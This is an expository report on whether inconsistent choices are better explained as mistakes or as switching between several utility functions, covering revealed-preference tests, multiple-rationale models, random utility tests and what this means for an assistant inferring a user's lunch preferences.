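# Modelling one person with several utility functions: can switching between objectives explain inconsistent choices, and which objective should an AI serve?

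## What it means to give one person several utility functions

Economists usually model a person as having one objective, and much of artificial intelligence research has adopted this model. Real choices often fit it badly. Suppose Ruth orders a salad in advance for next Tuesday's lunch. On Tuesday she cancels it and takes the fries, although prices have not changed and she has learned nothing new about either food.

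Ruth may have a single objective that she pursued badly. On this mistake reading, she wants the lunch that is best for her all things considered, which is the salad, but the smell from the kitchen tempted her to choose something else. Or she may have two objectives, one while she plans and another once she is hungry. On this switching reading, she pursues each objective perfectly well while it lasts. Economists have worked on the puzzle since the 1950s. It now matters in practice because engineers build systems that infer what a person wants from what she does, and what such a system should do depends on which reading is correct.

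### The vocabulary

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. If Ruth's utility function gives salad 2 and fries 1, she prefers salad to fries. Only the order of the numbers matters for a simple choice like this, so giving salad 200 instead of 2 describes the same preference. An ordering is a complete ranking of the options from best to worst, without numbers, such as salad, then soup, then fries. A menu is the set of options available in one choice, such as the salad, soup and fries that the canteen offers on Tuesday.

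Anyone who always takes the top option of one fixed ordering satisfies a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. If she chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from every smaller menu that contains it. Ruth picked salad over soup and fries, so she should still pick salad when the soup has run out. Her actual reversal is more basic than a breach of this condition, because her choice changed while the menu stayed the same. A fixed ordering allows this only if she is indifferent between the options she chose.

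Machine-learning researchers use a closely related function, the reward function. It gives a number to each combination of situation and action, and the numbers add up over time. Ruth might get a reward of 3 for eating fries while hungry at noon and a reward of -2 for working through a sluggish afternoon, for a total of 1.

A switching model gives one person several utility functions, but only one of them, the active utility function, governs her choice at a given moment. A trigger is an observable condition, such as hunger, a date or the presence of some option, that determines which function is active. The simplest switching model of Ruth has two orderings, salad over fries and fries over salad, with hunger as the trigger.

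Economists' usual definition of rationality does not exclude a person with several utility functions. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that the definition requires only that her preferences be complete and free of cycles, and that she take what she most prefers. Ruth meets it both when she is planning and when she is hungry. Two people who want different things are not irrational for disagreeing, they argue, and neither is a person who disagrees with her past self. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because a person has to live with her past self's choices in a way that strangers do not have to live with each other's. But it does show that inconsistency over time is not, by itself, proof of a mistake.

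### Four situations that look alike

Ruth's reversal could come from switching back and forth between utility functions, from a lasting change of taste, from two motives that conflict at the same moment, or from a single utility function that depends on circumstances.

The last of these is the easiest to mistake for switching. People like different food at breakfast and at dinner, and explaining this doesn't require a theory of divided selves. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982) set such cases aside in his Tanner Lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. He wrote of ordinary changes of mood, "There can be competition but there is no conflict." He illustrated the difference with a man booking a hotel room who knows he will want to watch the late film. Normally the man makes sure that the room has a television. If he is at odds with his later self, he asks for a room without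 one because he knows he will want to watch, and Schelling would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

The mathematics alone does not separate the two cases. We can write Ruth's utility as U(x, s), where x is the lunch and s is her state, hungry or full. U(x, hungry) ranks fries first and U(x, full) ranks salad first. Relabelling these as two utility functions, with hunger as the trigger, does not change the predicted choices at the counter. The two descriptions differ only in what Ruth wants, while full, for the time when she will be hungry. If she had the single function U and foresaw her appetite, she would use U(x, hungry) when ordering ahead and choose fries, but she ordered salad.

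So either she misjudged how hungry she would be, or she knew and meant to overrule herself. Misjudgment is plausible, since Daniel Kahneman, in *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption* (1994, online 2009), notes research indicating that people may lack skill in predicting their future tastes. If Ruth had misjudged, she would be glad of the chance to change her order, but if she meant to overrule herself, she might pay not to have that chance. A model built from counter purchases alone cannot separate these two cases, however many purchases the data contain. Separating them requires data on choices that Ruth makes in advance, ideally including choices about whether to keep her options open.

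A lasting change of taste differs from switching between objectives. If Ruth gives up meat in March and never goes back, she has had two utility functions in her life, but she no longer acts on the old one. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), the paper that opened the modern discussion, draws this distinction. Strotz supposed that most people start life overvaluing whatever is close at hand, and that parents and social pressure train them out of it. In some people the training changes the tastes themselves. Others only learn to behave consistently, and the old weighting occasionally returns for a while, in what Strotz called splurges, binges and extravagances. Both groups may look thrifty from a distance, but a switching model is needed only for the people who binge.

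In another case, Ruth stands at the counter and wants both lunches at once. The best-known economic model of this conflict comes from *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981). Shefrin (2025) describes it as the first formal economic model of two systems in one decision-maker, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted it among Thaler's contributions when it explained his Nobel prize. In their working version, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) took from the writer Donald McIntosh a distinction between purposes that change over time and purposes that clash at a single moment, and criticised Strotz for modelling only the change.

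Their solution was to model the person as a small organisation. It has one "doer" for each period, who controls that period's spending and cares about nothing else. With a line of credit and no restraint, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything. The organisation also has a "planner", who cares about the satisfaction of every doer and can restrain them in two ways. The planner can impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or make indulgence less enjoyable, for example through guilt. Guilt spoils some of the pleasure of whatever the doer still consumes, so the planner has to weigh that loss against the gain to later doers.

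Behaviour in this model is a compromise. The model fits well with someone eating half a portion of fries and feeling guilty, whereas a pure switching model predicts that the person will choose whatever the active function ranks highest. The models also differ in how a person might settle the conflict. According to a review of Schelling's work in Partisan Review (1984), selves who are present only one at a time cannot negotiate with each other. Planning Ruth can do little more than leave hungry Ruth a note or hide her wallet.

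### From broken plans to learned objectives

Strotz's own problem was why people abandon plans when nothing unexpected has happened. He supposed that at date τ a person values a whole path of consumption C by

Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt,

where u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is from today. As τ advances, the weights slide along with it, and the plan that was best yesterday need not be best today. Strotz proved that the person will reliably stick to the plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means that the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every further day of delay.

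Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of what happens otherwise. A person weights money t days away by 1/(1 + t) and has a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is worth 8 to him and the 30 is worth 10, so he plans to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 15, so he takes the 16. This is a case of present bias, the habit of giving immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones.

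In this report's terms, Strotz's consumer has a new utility function at every instant, each of the same form, and the date determines which one applies. Strotz accepted that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals." Such a person can bind his later selves, as Strotz did by taking his university salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest this gave up. Or he can plan only what his later selves will carry out. Strotz considered neither course irrational, but he thought that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they themselves choose, loses its meaning when the chooser is many individuals.

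Shefrin and Thaler found a gap in this. In their example, a man prefers fish for dinner at three in the afternoon but prefers meat at dinner time. He shops at three and knows that his preference will change. The change alone gives him no reason to buy the fish. He also needs the premise that his afternoon preference is the right one. They compare him with a diner who always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, but who would order the correct amount if he phoned at three. This man recognises his evening orders as a bias, so binding himself makes sense. Both men want one thing in the afternoon and another in the evening, and the second man's case is a mistake only because he judges his evening orders to be one.

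Ruth could be either man.

The philosopher Jon Elster modelled a theory of imperfect rationality on Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, described a corporate dining room that served only the lunches people had ordered by telephone at 9:30, soon after breakfast. He also recalled going to bed as a boy with one blanket too few, to toughen himself for the Antarctic. Every night he woke up cold and cursed the warm boy who had made that decision. Decades later, Schelling still could not tell whether both boys would have been glad of the decision if his Antarctic dreams had come true. Kahneman, quoted by Miller and Yampolskiy, described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves, which may have incompatible preferences".

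The question reached AI through attempts to learn objectives from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains what a person does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as assuming that the person approximately maximises a sum of rewards, with some allowance for random slips. Suppose the method is given a hundred of Ruth's lunches, fifty salads ordered ahead and fifty plates of fries bought at the counter, with no record of when she decided. The single reward function that fits best has her indifferent between the two, although she was not indifferent at any point in the record. The paper also objects more generally that it is unclear what it means to align a system with a person whose preferences change or conflict across contexts.

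In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala (2016) had earlier objected on psychological grounds, arguing that a utility function treats preferences as a black box and so has trouble with inner conflict. In one of his examples, a child sees a tray of five treats and a tray of two, points at one, and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to their pointing would imply that they prefer fewer treats, which is absurd. These choices are plainly mistakes, and any theory that attributes every inconsistent choice to a separate objective has to explain why they are different.

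Sotala proposed that human values are concepts that group situations a person has previously found rewarding, and that the good or bad feeling attached to these concepts changes with context. Rats, for instance, normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but rats deprived of salt begin to want them, even before they have tasted salt in that state. Hunger could change how Ruth feels about fries in the same way. This explains why her choice varies with her state, but not why she regrets it. Sotala conceded that his framework does not fully account for people who act against their higher-order desires, and thought it would need separate mental modules for short-term and long-term reward.

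A more speculative model treats the mind as many subsystems, each of which tracks some variable, such as hunger or social standing, and prompts action when that variable drifts from its target. A utility function might then describe one subsystem well but the whole person badly, because her behaviour results from the interaction of the subsystems, which need not maximise anything. When one subsystem is in control, as may happen in narrow decisions, she looks like the textbook consumer. When several influence her behaviour together, she may look consistent for a while, until the balance between them changes. This is a guess about how the brain works. If it is roughly right, though, a switching model covers only the special case in which the subsystems take turns, so it is a substantial assumption that a person has several utility functions and follows one at a time.

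### The assistant at noon

Suppose an AI assistant manages Ruth's lunch orders, and at noon on Tuesday she tells it to cancel the salad she had planned and get fries. If her request is a mistake, the assistant already knows she wants the salad, and it should keep the salad order or at least argue with her. If she has instead switched utility functions, the one she had when planning favours the salad and the one she has when hungry favours the fries. An assistant that keeps the salad order is then choosing the first over the second.

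The mistake reading also assumes that a coherent objective lies beneath the incoherent choices, even though it sounds like the cautious default. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* calls this latent rationality, and raises the question of whether Kahneman was relying on it when he endorsed Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's approach to behavioural economics. Kahneman's own essay suggests judging a choice instead by how its outcome feels to the person who lives through it, whether or not the choice is consistent with her others. That would give the assistant some evidence beyond her orders, which cannot settle what her objective is. The assistant would still have to decide how to weigh an enjoyable lunch against a sluggish afternoon.

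Schelling put the helper's problem as "how do we decide which side we are on?" and noticed a bias in his own answers. When he considered the man who will not get out of bed, he sided with the man who had set the alarm, but he wrote only while awake, so the self that might prefer bed was not represented. An assistant that asks Ruth what she wants has the same problem. She will say salad at half past nine and fries at noon, so whoever programs the time of the question partly determines her lunch.

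## Checking whether one utility function fits, and counting how many are needed

Before giving Ruth two utility functions, a modeller should check whether one would do. For short menus like the canteen's, the modeller can test independence of irrelevant alternatives by looking for an option that she chose from a large menu but passed over when some of the other options were removed. Purchases need a different test because a shopper chooses quantities, and her menu is everything she can afford at the day's prices.

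### Testing a single function on purchases

Suppose Ruth buys only apples and bread. On her first trip an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On her second trip the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves.

| | Cost of 2 apples, 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples, 2 loaves | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, prices (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | 2 apples, 4 loaves |
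| Second trip, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | 4 apples, 2 loaves |

On each trip she spent 10 and turned down a basket that would have cost 8. The first trip suggests that she prefers the bread basket, since she could have bought the apple basket and had money left for more food. The second trip suggests the reverse. If she prefers more food to less, no single utility function can explain both purchases.

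In longer records, the contradiction can be a cycle in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A without reversing herself on any one pair. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference also covers these cases. It counts A as preferred to B if she bought A when she could have afforded B, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. She violates the axiom if A is preferred to B in this sense and she buys B at prices that make A strictly cheaper. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function fits it. The modeller can therefore test whether a single function fits without guessing its formula.

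The axiom gives only a pass or a fail, and one careless purchase can be enough to fail. Afriat's efficiency index measures how bad the failure is. It uses a number e between 0 and 1, and a purchase counts as evidence of a preference only if the rejected basket cost no more than e times what Ruth spent. Lowering e removes the comparisons in which the rejected basket would have saved her only a little. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. At e = 0.9 the limit is 9, and the contradiction remains because Ruth's rejected baskets cost 8. At e = 0.8 the limit is 8, and the contradiction disappears because neither rejected basket is strictly cheaper than that. Her index is therefore 0.8, which means that some utility function ranks each basket she bought above everything more than 20% cheaper.

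A trader could take the lost fifth from her. At the first trip's prices, he buys the apple basket for 8 and sells her the bread basket for 10. At the second trip's prices, he buys the bread basket for 8 and sells her the apple basket for 10. He ends up with no food and a profit of 4, a fifth of the 20 she spent.

The Houtman–Maks index counts choices instead of money. It is the largest number of her choices that a single utility function can fit, here one out of two. This index has an obvious appeal for anyone who suspects switching, because it divides the record into choices that one function explains and a remainder that might belong to another. Of Ruth's hundred lunches, half salad and half fries, one ordering without ties would fit fifty, and a second would fit all the rest. The index has a weakness, though, which Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, point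 out in their online appendix: it may discard a whole choice over a contradiction that a tiny change in the budget would remove. (The swaps index, another alternative, counts the available options that an ordering places above the chosen ones.)

### How consistent people are

Choi and colleagues gave the test to 1,182 adults from an online survey panel representative of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose a position on a line drawn by the computer, and each position stood for one way of dividing points between a blue account and a red one. The slope of the line set the rate at which they could trade blue points for red, as prices do in a shop. At the end, the computer randomly picked one round and one of its two accounts, and paid the participant one euro for every four points in that account. A cautious person splits the points evenly,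 and a bold one puts them all in the account where the line allows more points, but either passes the test by following the same policy throughout.

The average efficiency score was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. No natural cut-off separates consistent people from inconsistent ones, so Choi and colleagues compared their participants with 25,000 simulated people who chose at random and averaged 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the simulated ones. But only 22.8% of the real participants had no contradictions at all, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold suggested by the economist Hal Varian.

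So one utility function approximates many people's choices fairly well but describes few people's choices exactly. It is harder to say why. In their 2013 working version, Choi and colleagues list slips, such as miscalculating a payoff, and simple rules that people adopt when a problem is too much work. They also allow that a participant's utility may depend on something the experimenter does not observe, possibly time. Her choices still satisfy the axiom if this hidden factor stays fixed through all 25 rounds, but her preferences can reverse if it changes. This kind of switching lowers the index just as slips do.

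Choi and colleagues tend to interpret a low score as poor decision-making. They found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, and the association remained after controlling for income, education and several other factors. This is only weak evidence that low scores reflect mistakes, because a person with two stable objectives who keeps undoing her own plans might also end up poorer.

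Someone can also get a perfect score of 1 by following a poor rule, such as putting every point into the blue account even though blue is the more expensive colour on many lines and red has the same chance of paying out. To catch such cases, the researchers added to each person's record a mirror image with the two colours swapped, which lowered the average score to 0.733. An assistant that learned the blue-only person's utility function from the original record would find one that fits her choices but that she would probably reject.

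Consistency in one setting is also a poor guide to consistency in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain a similar task with 22 rounds, and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. Average consistency scores were nearly identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but individuals' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated on all four indices the researchers used. In a second experiment, scores correlated moderately between tasks, at 0.41 between decisions about risk and decisions about sharing money with a stranger.

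The similar averages are misleading as well. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares among her own budgets thousands of times, and checked whether her real score beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment 77% of people passed, compared with 23% in the supermarket. A score of 0.946 is therefore much weaker evidence of consistency for a shopper than 0.941 is for a participant in the experiment, because the shopper's budgets gave her fewer chances to contradict herself. The supermarket figures also add up a whole month's purchases, so a customer who buys meat when hungry and vegetables when full could buy the same mix every month and appear consistent.

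### Adding orderings until everything fits

When one utility function can't explain a person's choices, several might. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies the smallest number of preference orderings needed to explain such choices. It starts from a complete record of the one option a person chooses from every possible menu drawn from N options. A collection of orderings explains the record if every chosen option is the best on its menu according to at least one ordering in the collection. Any ordering may apply to any menu. The smallest number needed is one exactly when the record satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

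Their first example is a diner from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. Offered steak or chicken, he orders chicken. When the menu also lists frog's legs, he orders steak. No single ordering can explain both choices, because adding frog's legs reverses his choice between steak and chicken. Two orderings can explain them if he ranks steak above chicken when frog's legs are on the menu and chicken above steak when they are not.

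The explanation is persuasive, but it is an odd argument for several objectives, because it has the diner wanting a good dinner throughout, with only his information changing. On this usual account, which Kalai and colleagues take from the economist Amartya Sen, he infers that a restaurant serving frog's legs can probably cook a steak.

A better case of two motives is a person who does the moral thing unless it requires too much sacrifice, and otherwise looks after himself. Suppose a charity collector lets a man give £5 or nothing, and he gives £5. If the collector adds the option of giving £500, the most generous option is now too great a sacrifice, so he acts selfishly and gives nothing. His choices fit two orderings of the options, one by generosity and one by self-interest.

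The count can also miss a second motive. Suppose Ruth picks the healthiest lunch if anything on the menu counts as healthy, and the tastiest lunch otherwise. She has two motives, but a single ordering can reproduce all her choices. If salad and soup count as healthy, salad is the healthier of the two, and fries taste better than pizza, that ordering is salad, soup, fries, pizza. Kalai and colleagues prove that one ordering always suffices for rules of this form. The charitable man's rule has a different form because his switch depends on how the most generous option scores for self-interest, while Ruth's depends on how the healthiest option scores for health.

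With enough orderings, every record has an explanation. An easy way to see this is to write one ordering for each option, with that option at the top, and to use whichever ordering has the chosen option first. That takes N orderings. A small refinement saves one:

1. Pick an option b that the person does not choose from the full menu.
2. For every other option a, write an ordering with a first and b second. This makes N − 1 orderings.
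3. If she chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ordering with a first explains it.
4. If she chooses b, the menu is not the full one, so it lacks some option x. The ordering with x first and b second explains the choice, because with x missing, b is the best available.

This argument holds whatever the person does. The diner has three options, so two orderings would have fit any choices he made. His story is convincing because the trigger is so simple.

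Worse, Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of possible records that need all N − 1 orderings approaches 100% as N grows. They suppose that N − 2 orderings are enough to explain a record. If two orderings have the same top option, the modeller can move it to the bottom of one without losing any explanation, so we may assume that the top options all differ. At least two options, a and b, are then not at the top of any ordering. Let T be the set of top options from the orderings that rank a above b. The person can never choose a from a menu that contains a, b and all of T, because every ordering that ranks a above b has its own top option on the menu, and the other orderings rank b above a. With 20 options, there are at least 512 such menus if we label a and b to make T as small as possible. Someone who chose at random would almost certainly pick a from at least one of them. Their formula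 implies that, with 20 options, 18 or fewer orderings can explain fewer than 2 in 1,000 possible records.

If a person's choices have no pattern, the method returns about as many objectives as there are options. A small number of objectives is informative only because most records of choices cannot be explained by so few.

### A perfect fit with the wrong orderings

A small number of utility functions can fit a person's choices even if she isn't switching between objectives. Suppose she ranks four wines from 1, the best, to 4, the worst, and always takes the second-best on offer. From all four she takes 2, from 1, 3 and 4 she takes 3, and from 3 and 4 she takes 4. She has one ranking and follows one rule, but Kalai and colleagues show how to build orderings that reproduce her choices, and two are enough for four options.

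| Ordering | Menus on which it gives her choice |
|---|---|
| 2 > 1 > 4 > 3 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,3,4} |
| 3 > 4 > 1 > 2 | {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |

Together, the two orderings reproduce all eleven choices, but neither resembles her ranking, 1 > 2 > 3 > 4, or the rule she follows. The second places wine 2 last, although she chooses it whenever the full list is available. Someone who took this ordering to be one of her objectives would serve her wine 3 and keep wine 2 away from her. The condition for switching is just as strange, since the second ordering applies when exactly one of the two best wines is on the menu, and the first applies otherwise.

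The number of orderings needed here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, N, rounded up, so a list of a thousand wines needs only ten. A count far below the maximum of N − 1 therefore does not show that the person really has those orderings.

It takes nearly N − 1 orderings to model a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale, but Kalai and colleagues suggest a much simpler account, in which the voter balances two opposed motives in every choice. Shefrin and Thaler modelled this kind of conflict at a single moment, which a switching model handles badly. A recruiter who finds the best-represented field among the applicants, and then hires the best person in that field, needs one ordering for each field, even though he ranks candidates in the same way throughout.

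Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the count is crude. They write that the two-ordering account of the diner is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ordering applies, and they call for work on more structured versions. A modeller should require any switching model to have few utility functions and a trigger that she can state in a sentence, preferably before she looks at the data.

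### Limiting the number of functions, and the trigger

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that specifying how the different selves produce a decision is often not enough to restore testability. In the models they study, the selves do not take turns; a rule combines all their utility functions into one decision. Even when the researcher knows this rule exactly, the models typically have no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves.

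Ambrus and Rozen measure a person's irrationality by the number of times she violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and show that the range of behaviour a model is guaranteed to explain grows in proportion to the number of utility functions. An earlier working version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, finds that five utility functions per violation are generally enough, under an extra assumption about their scale. A person with four violations would then need at most twenty. Many people will need fewer, but the limit shows how quickly adding utility functions lets a theory fit choices that would otherwise count against it.

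The modeller's freedom to choose after the fact what triggers each utility function matters as much as the number of functions. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, by Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), calls Kalai and colleagues' model "non-testable" and develops an alternative without triggers. A person has several inner voters, who all take part in every choice, and she accepts any option that at least one of them ranks first. This rules out some behaviour. If she finds x, y and z all acceptable when all three are available, she cannot reject z when only x and z are left, because the voter who ranked z first still does. Adding more voters cannot make the model fit a record in which she does reject it. However, the modeller has to know every option the person would accept, and a till receipt shows only what she took.

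In *Choice via Dual Ownership*, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026) allow exactly two preferences and study rules for which one "owns" each menu, meaning that it decides the choice. Under the first rule, ownership may pass from one preference to the other as a menu grows, but it cannot pass back. For example, a parent might let a child choose from a few options but take over when the list gets long. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi prove that a record of choices fits this rule exactly when independence of irrelevant alternatives fails at most once along any series of menus in which each contains the one before.

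Under their second rule, one ordering decides every choice between two options, and either ordering may decide choices from longer menus. This suits a person who settles pairs quickly and thinks harder about longer lists. The rule fits her record only if her choices from pairs do not form a cycle and her choices from longer menus that contradict the pairs fit a single ordering of their own. A third rule takes the top option from each ordering and selects the one that ranks higher in the other ordering, accepting both if they tie.

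Two orderings with a free trigger fitted all of the wine drinker's choices, but two orderings with a simple trigger cannot. She always takes the worse wine from a pair, so the ordering for pairs must be 4 > 3 > 2 > 1. That ordering would give 3 from {1,2,3} and 4 from {2,3,4}, but she takes 2 and 3. Both menus must therefore belong to the second ordering, which would have to rank 2 above 3 and also 3 above 2, so the second rule fails. The first rule fails too, because her choice changes twice as the menu shrinks from the full list to {2,3,4} and then to {3,4}, although the wine she had been choosing is still there each time.

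Counting every possible record shows roughly how much the trigger matters. Four options make six pairs, four triples and one full menu, so choosing one option from each menu gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 possible records.

| Model of choice from four options | Records it fits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 24 | 0.1% |
| Two orderings, one of which decides all pairs | 2,616 | 13% |
| Two orderings, any trigger | 17,664 | 85% |

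These shares are also the chances that someone choosing at random would pass, the same comparison that Choi and colleagues made with their simulated participants. If a modeller puts no limit on what can trigger a switch between orderings, two orderings will fit a complete record of random choices among four options 85% of the time.

With more options, two orderings can fail to explain a person's choices, whatever triggers the switch between them. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi give the example of a person who first rules out any option that another on the menu clearly beats, then takes her favourite of the rest. Her favourites, in order, are x, y and z. From a menu of these three, she takes x. If the menu also includes an option that clearly beats x, she takes y. If it includes a further option that clearly beats both x and y, she takes z. All three menus contain x, y and z, but she chooses a different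 one each time, so each menu needs its own ordering and no model with only two can explain all three choices.

Fitting does not always identify both objectives, either. Under the second rule, the choices from pairs determine the first ordering completely. The second ordering can be inferred only from the choices where it overrules the first, so any ordering that agrees with those few choices fits equally well.

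Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's rules have an important gap for someone modelling Ruth, because the trigger always lies in the menu or in the two preferences, and Ruth's menu did not change. To apply any of these methods to her, the modeller has to treat the canteen's menu at half past nine and the same menu at noon as different situations, and then check whether a single ordering fits each. If nobody records what sets off the switch, the modeller can assume that the active function is drawn at random, as in a random utility model, and test that assumption against how often each option is chosen.

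### The cost of finding the smallest set

If one ordering fits a complete record, finding it is easy. The modeller ranks first the option the person takes from the full menu, then the option she takes from what remains, and so on until nothing is left. If no single ordering fits, finding the smallest set of orderings that does is much harder. The modeller has to sort the observed choices into as few groups as possible, so that one ordering can explain each group. Two choices cannot share a group if the person chose different options and both options were on both menus.

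Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, proved that finding the smallest number of utility functions that explains a record of choices is NP-complete when the record can cover any collection of menus. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed set of utility functions explains the record, but nobody knows a method that finds the smallest set quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof shows that such a method would also solve a well-known hard problem, dividing a network into the fewest groups in which every member is linked to every other.

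The search has a more manageable time bound when the record is complete, with one choice from each menu. This bound grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial in the size of the record. But it helps less than it seems to, because complete records are enormous: twenty options make more than a million menus. Real people's records are incomplete, so they fall under the hard case.

The result concerns the worst case, and a computer may well find the best answer for a few dozen choices. On larger records, a program may return three objectives when two would be enough. Restricting the trigger in advance also helps, because a modeller who already knows which choices belong together only has to check whether a single ordering fits each group.

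### Writing the date into the outcome

Defenders of switching models can answer the charge that their theory fits anything by pointing out that a single utility function can too. For example, Ruth's groceries can be described as "the bread basket on Monday" and "the apple basket on Thursday". Monday's basket was not for sale on Thursday, so the two purchases no longer contradict each other. A utility function that gives 1 to everything she bought, on the day she bought it, and 0 to everything else fits her choices exactly.

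This is correct. In their own model, Kalai and colleagues liken a group of menus that share an ordering to a state of the world, and a single function is enough once each option's description includes the state. Without restrictions, both theories fit every record and predict nothing about what Ruth will buy on Friday.

It matters which date the function includes, though. Ruth's advance order and her decision at noon were both about Tuesday's lunch, so her reversal still contradicts a single function over dated meals. Such a function can rank fries above salad on Tuesdays and below it on Wednesdays, but it cannot rank Tuesday's salad both above and below Tuesday's fries.

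To make a single function fit again, the modeller also has to include the date of the decision in each outcome, so that "fries on Tuesday, chosen on Tuesday" is a different outcome from "fries on Tuesday, chosen the week before". The function then amounts to a switching model in which the date of the decision triggers the switch.

Some additions to the description are reasonable. In Sen's example, a guest at a tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake. She breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives if only size counts, but she may not want to look greedy. Kalai and colleagues agree that anyone who knows this should include it in the model, and should then prefer a single utility function to several orderings, even if very few orderings would suffice. The addition is justified because the evidence for it does not come from the choices it explains. It also leads to new predictions,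 such as that the guest will take the largest slice when she is alone in the kitchen. A hunger trigger for Ruth could likewise be proved wrong, since it implies that she will choose the salad again if she eats a sandwich at eleven.

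## Testing whether the active utility function is drawn at random

If nobody records when Ruth was hungry, the log may show just that she took salad on 70 days and fries on 30, always from the same menu. A random utility model treats the switching as a lottery. Chance selects her active utility function before each choice, with fixed probabilities that do not depend on the menu, and she then takes whatever this function ranks highest. The probability that she chooses x from a menu S is therefore

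P(x, S) = the total probability of all orderings that rank x above everything else in S.

The model doesn't require Ruth to pick a utility function at random. If her hunger determines which one is active and nobody else can see how hungry she is, her choices will look random to others. Economists also fit the model to choices pooled from many people, and *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) points out that the randomness can stand either for one person's varying assessments or for unobserved differences between people. If 100 people each had one fixed ordering and 70 of them preferred salad, their choices would show the same shares as Ruth's. Testing whether one person has several objectives therefore requires choices made by one person.

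Choices from a single menu can't test the model, because however often the person picks each option, some set of probabilities over the utility functions will match those frequencies. The modeller needs choices from several menus that have options in common.

### Consistent orderings with cyclical majorities

Suppose a person has three orderings of the options a, b and c, and each is active a third of the time.

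| Active ordering | a over b | b over c | c over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | yes | yes | no |
| b > c > a | no | yes | yes |
| c > a > b | yes | no | yes |
| How often | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

She usually chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. Anyone who takes the option she chooses more often in each pair as the one she prefers will conclude that her preferences are cyclic, although each of her orderings is consistent. The same pattern arises in voting as Condorcet's paradox, with three voters in place of her three orderings.

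*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an innocent explanation for the example. A doctoral student meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 of 30 cases. He doubts her rationality until she explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays and opposite the coffee shop on Fridays.

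The example also yields a test. Every ordering of three options makes at least one of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" true, and at most two, because all three together would be a cycle and none of them would be the same cycle in reverse. The person's choice probabilities are averages over her orderings, so they must satisfy

1 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2.

The adviser's three probabilities add up to exactly 2, the most the model allows. If each were 0.8, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of orderings could produce those probabilities. Psychologists call these limits the triangle inequalities. With up to five options, a set of pairwise choice probabilities fits some random utility model exactly when every group of three options satisfies these inequalities. With six or more, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

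A fellow student has an adviser who looks more sensible. He picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, so his majority choices follow the ordering A, B, C. But his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2, so the model fails. If he ranks A below B 10% of the time and B below C 10% of the time, he can rank A below C at most 20% of the time, yet he picks C over A 30% of the time. As *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes, passing either the majority test or the triangle test does not imply passing the other.

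The triangle test is fairly easy to pass with a single group of three options. If we picked the three probabilities at random between 0 and 1, they would pass two-thirds of the time. Five options contain ten such groups, which makes the test much harder to pass.

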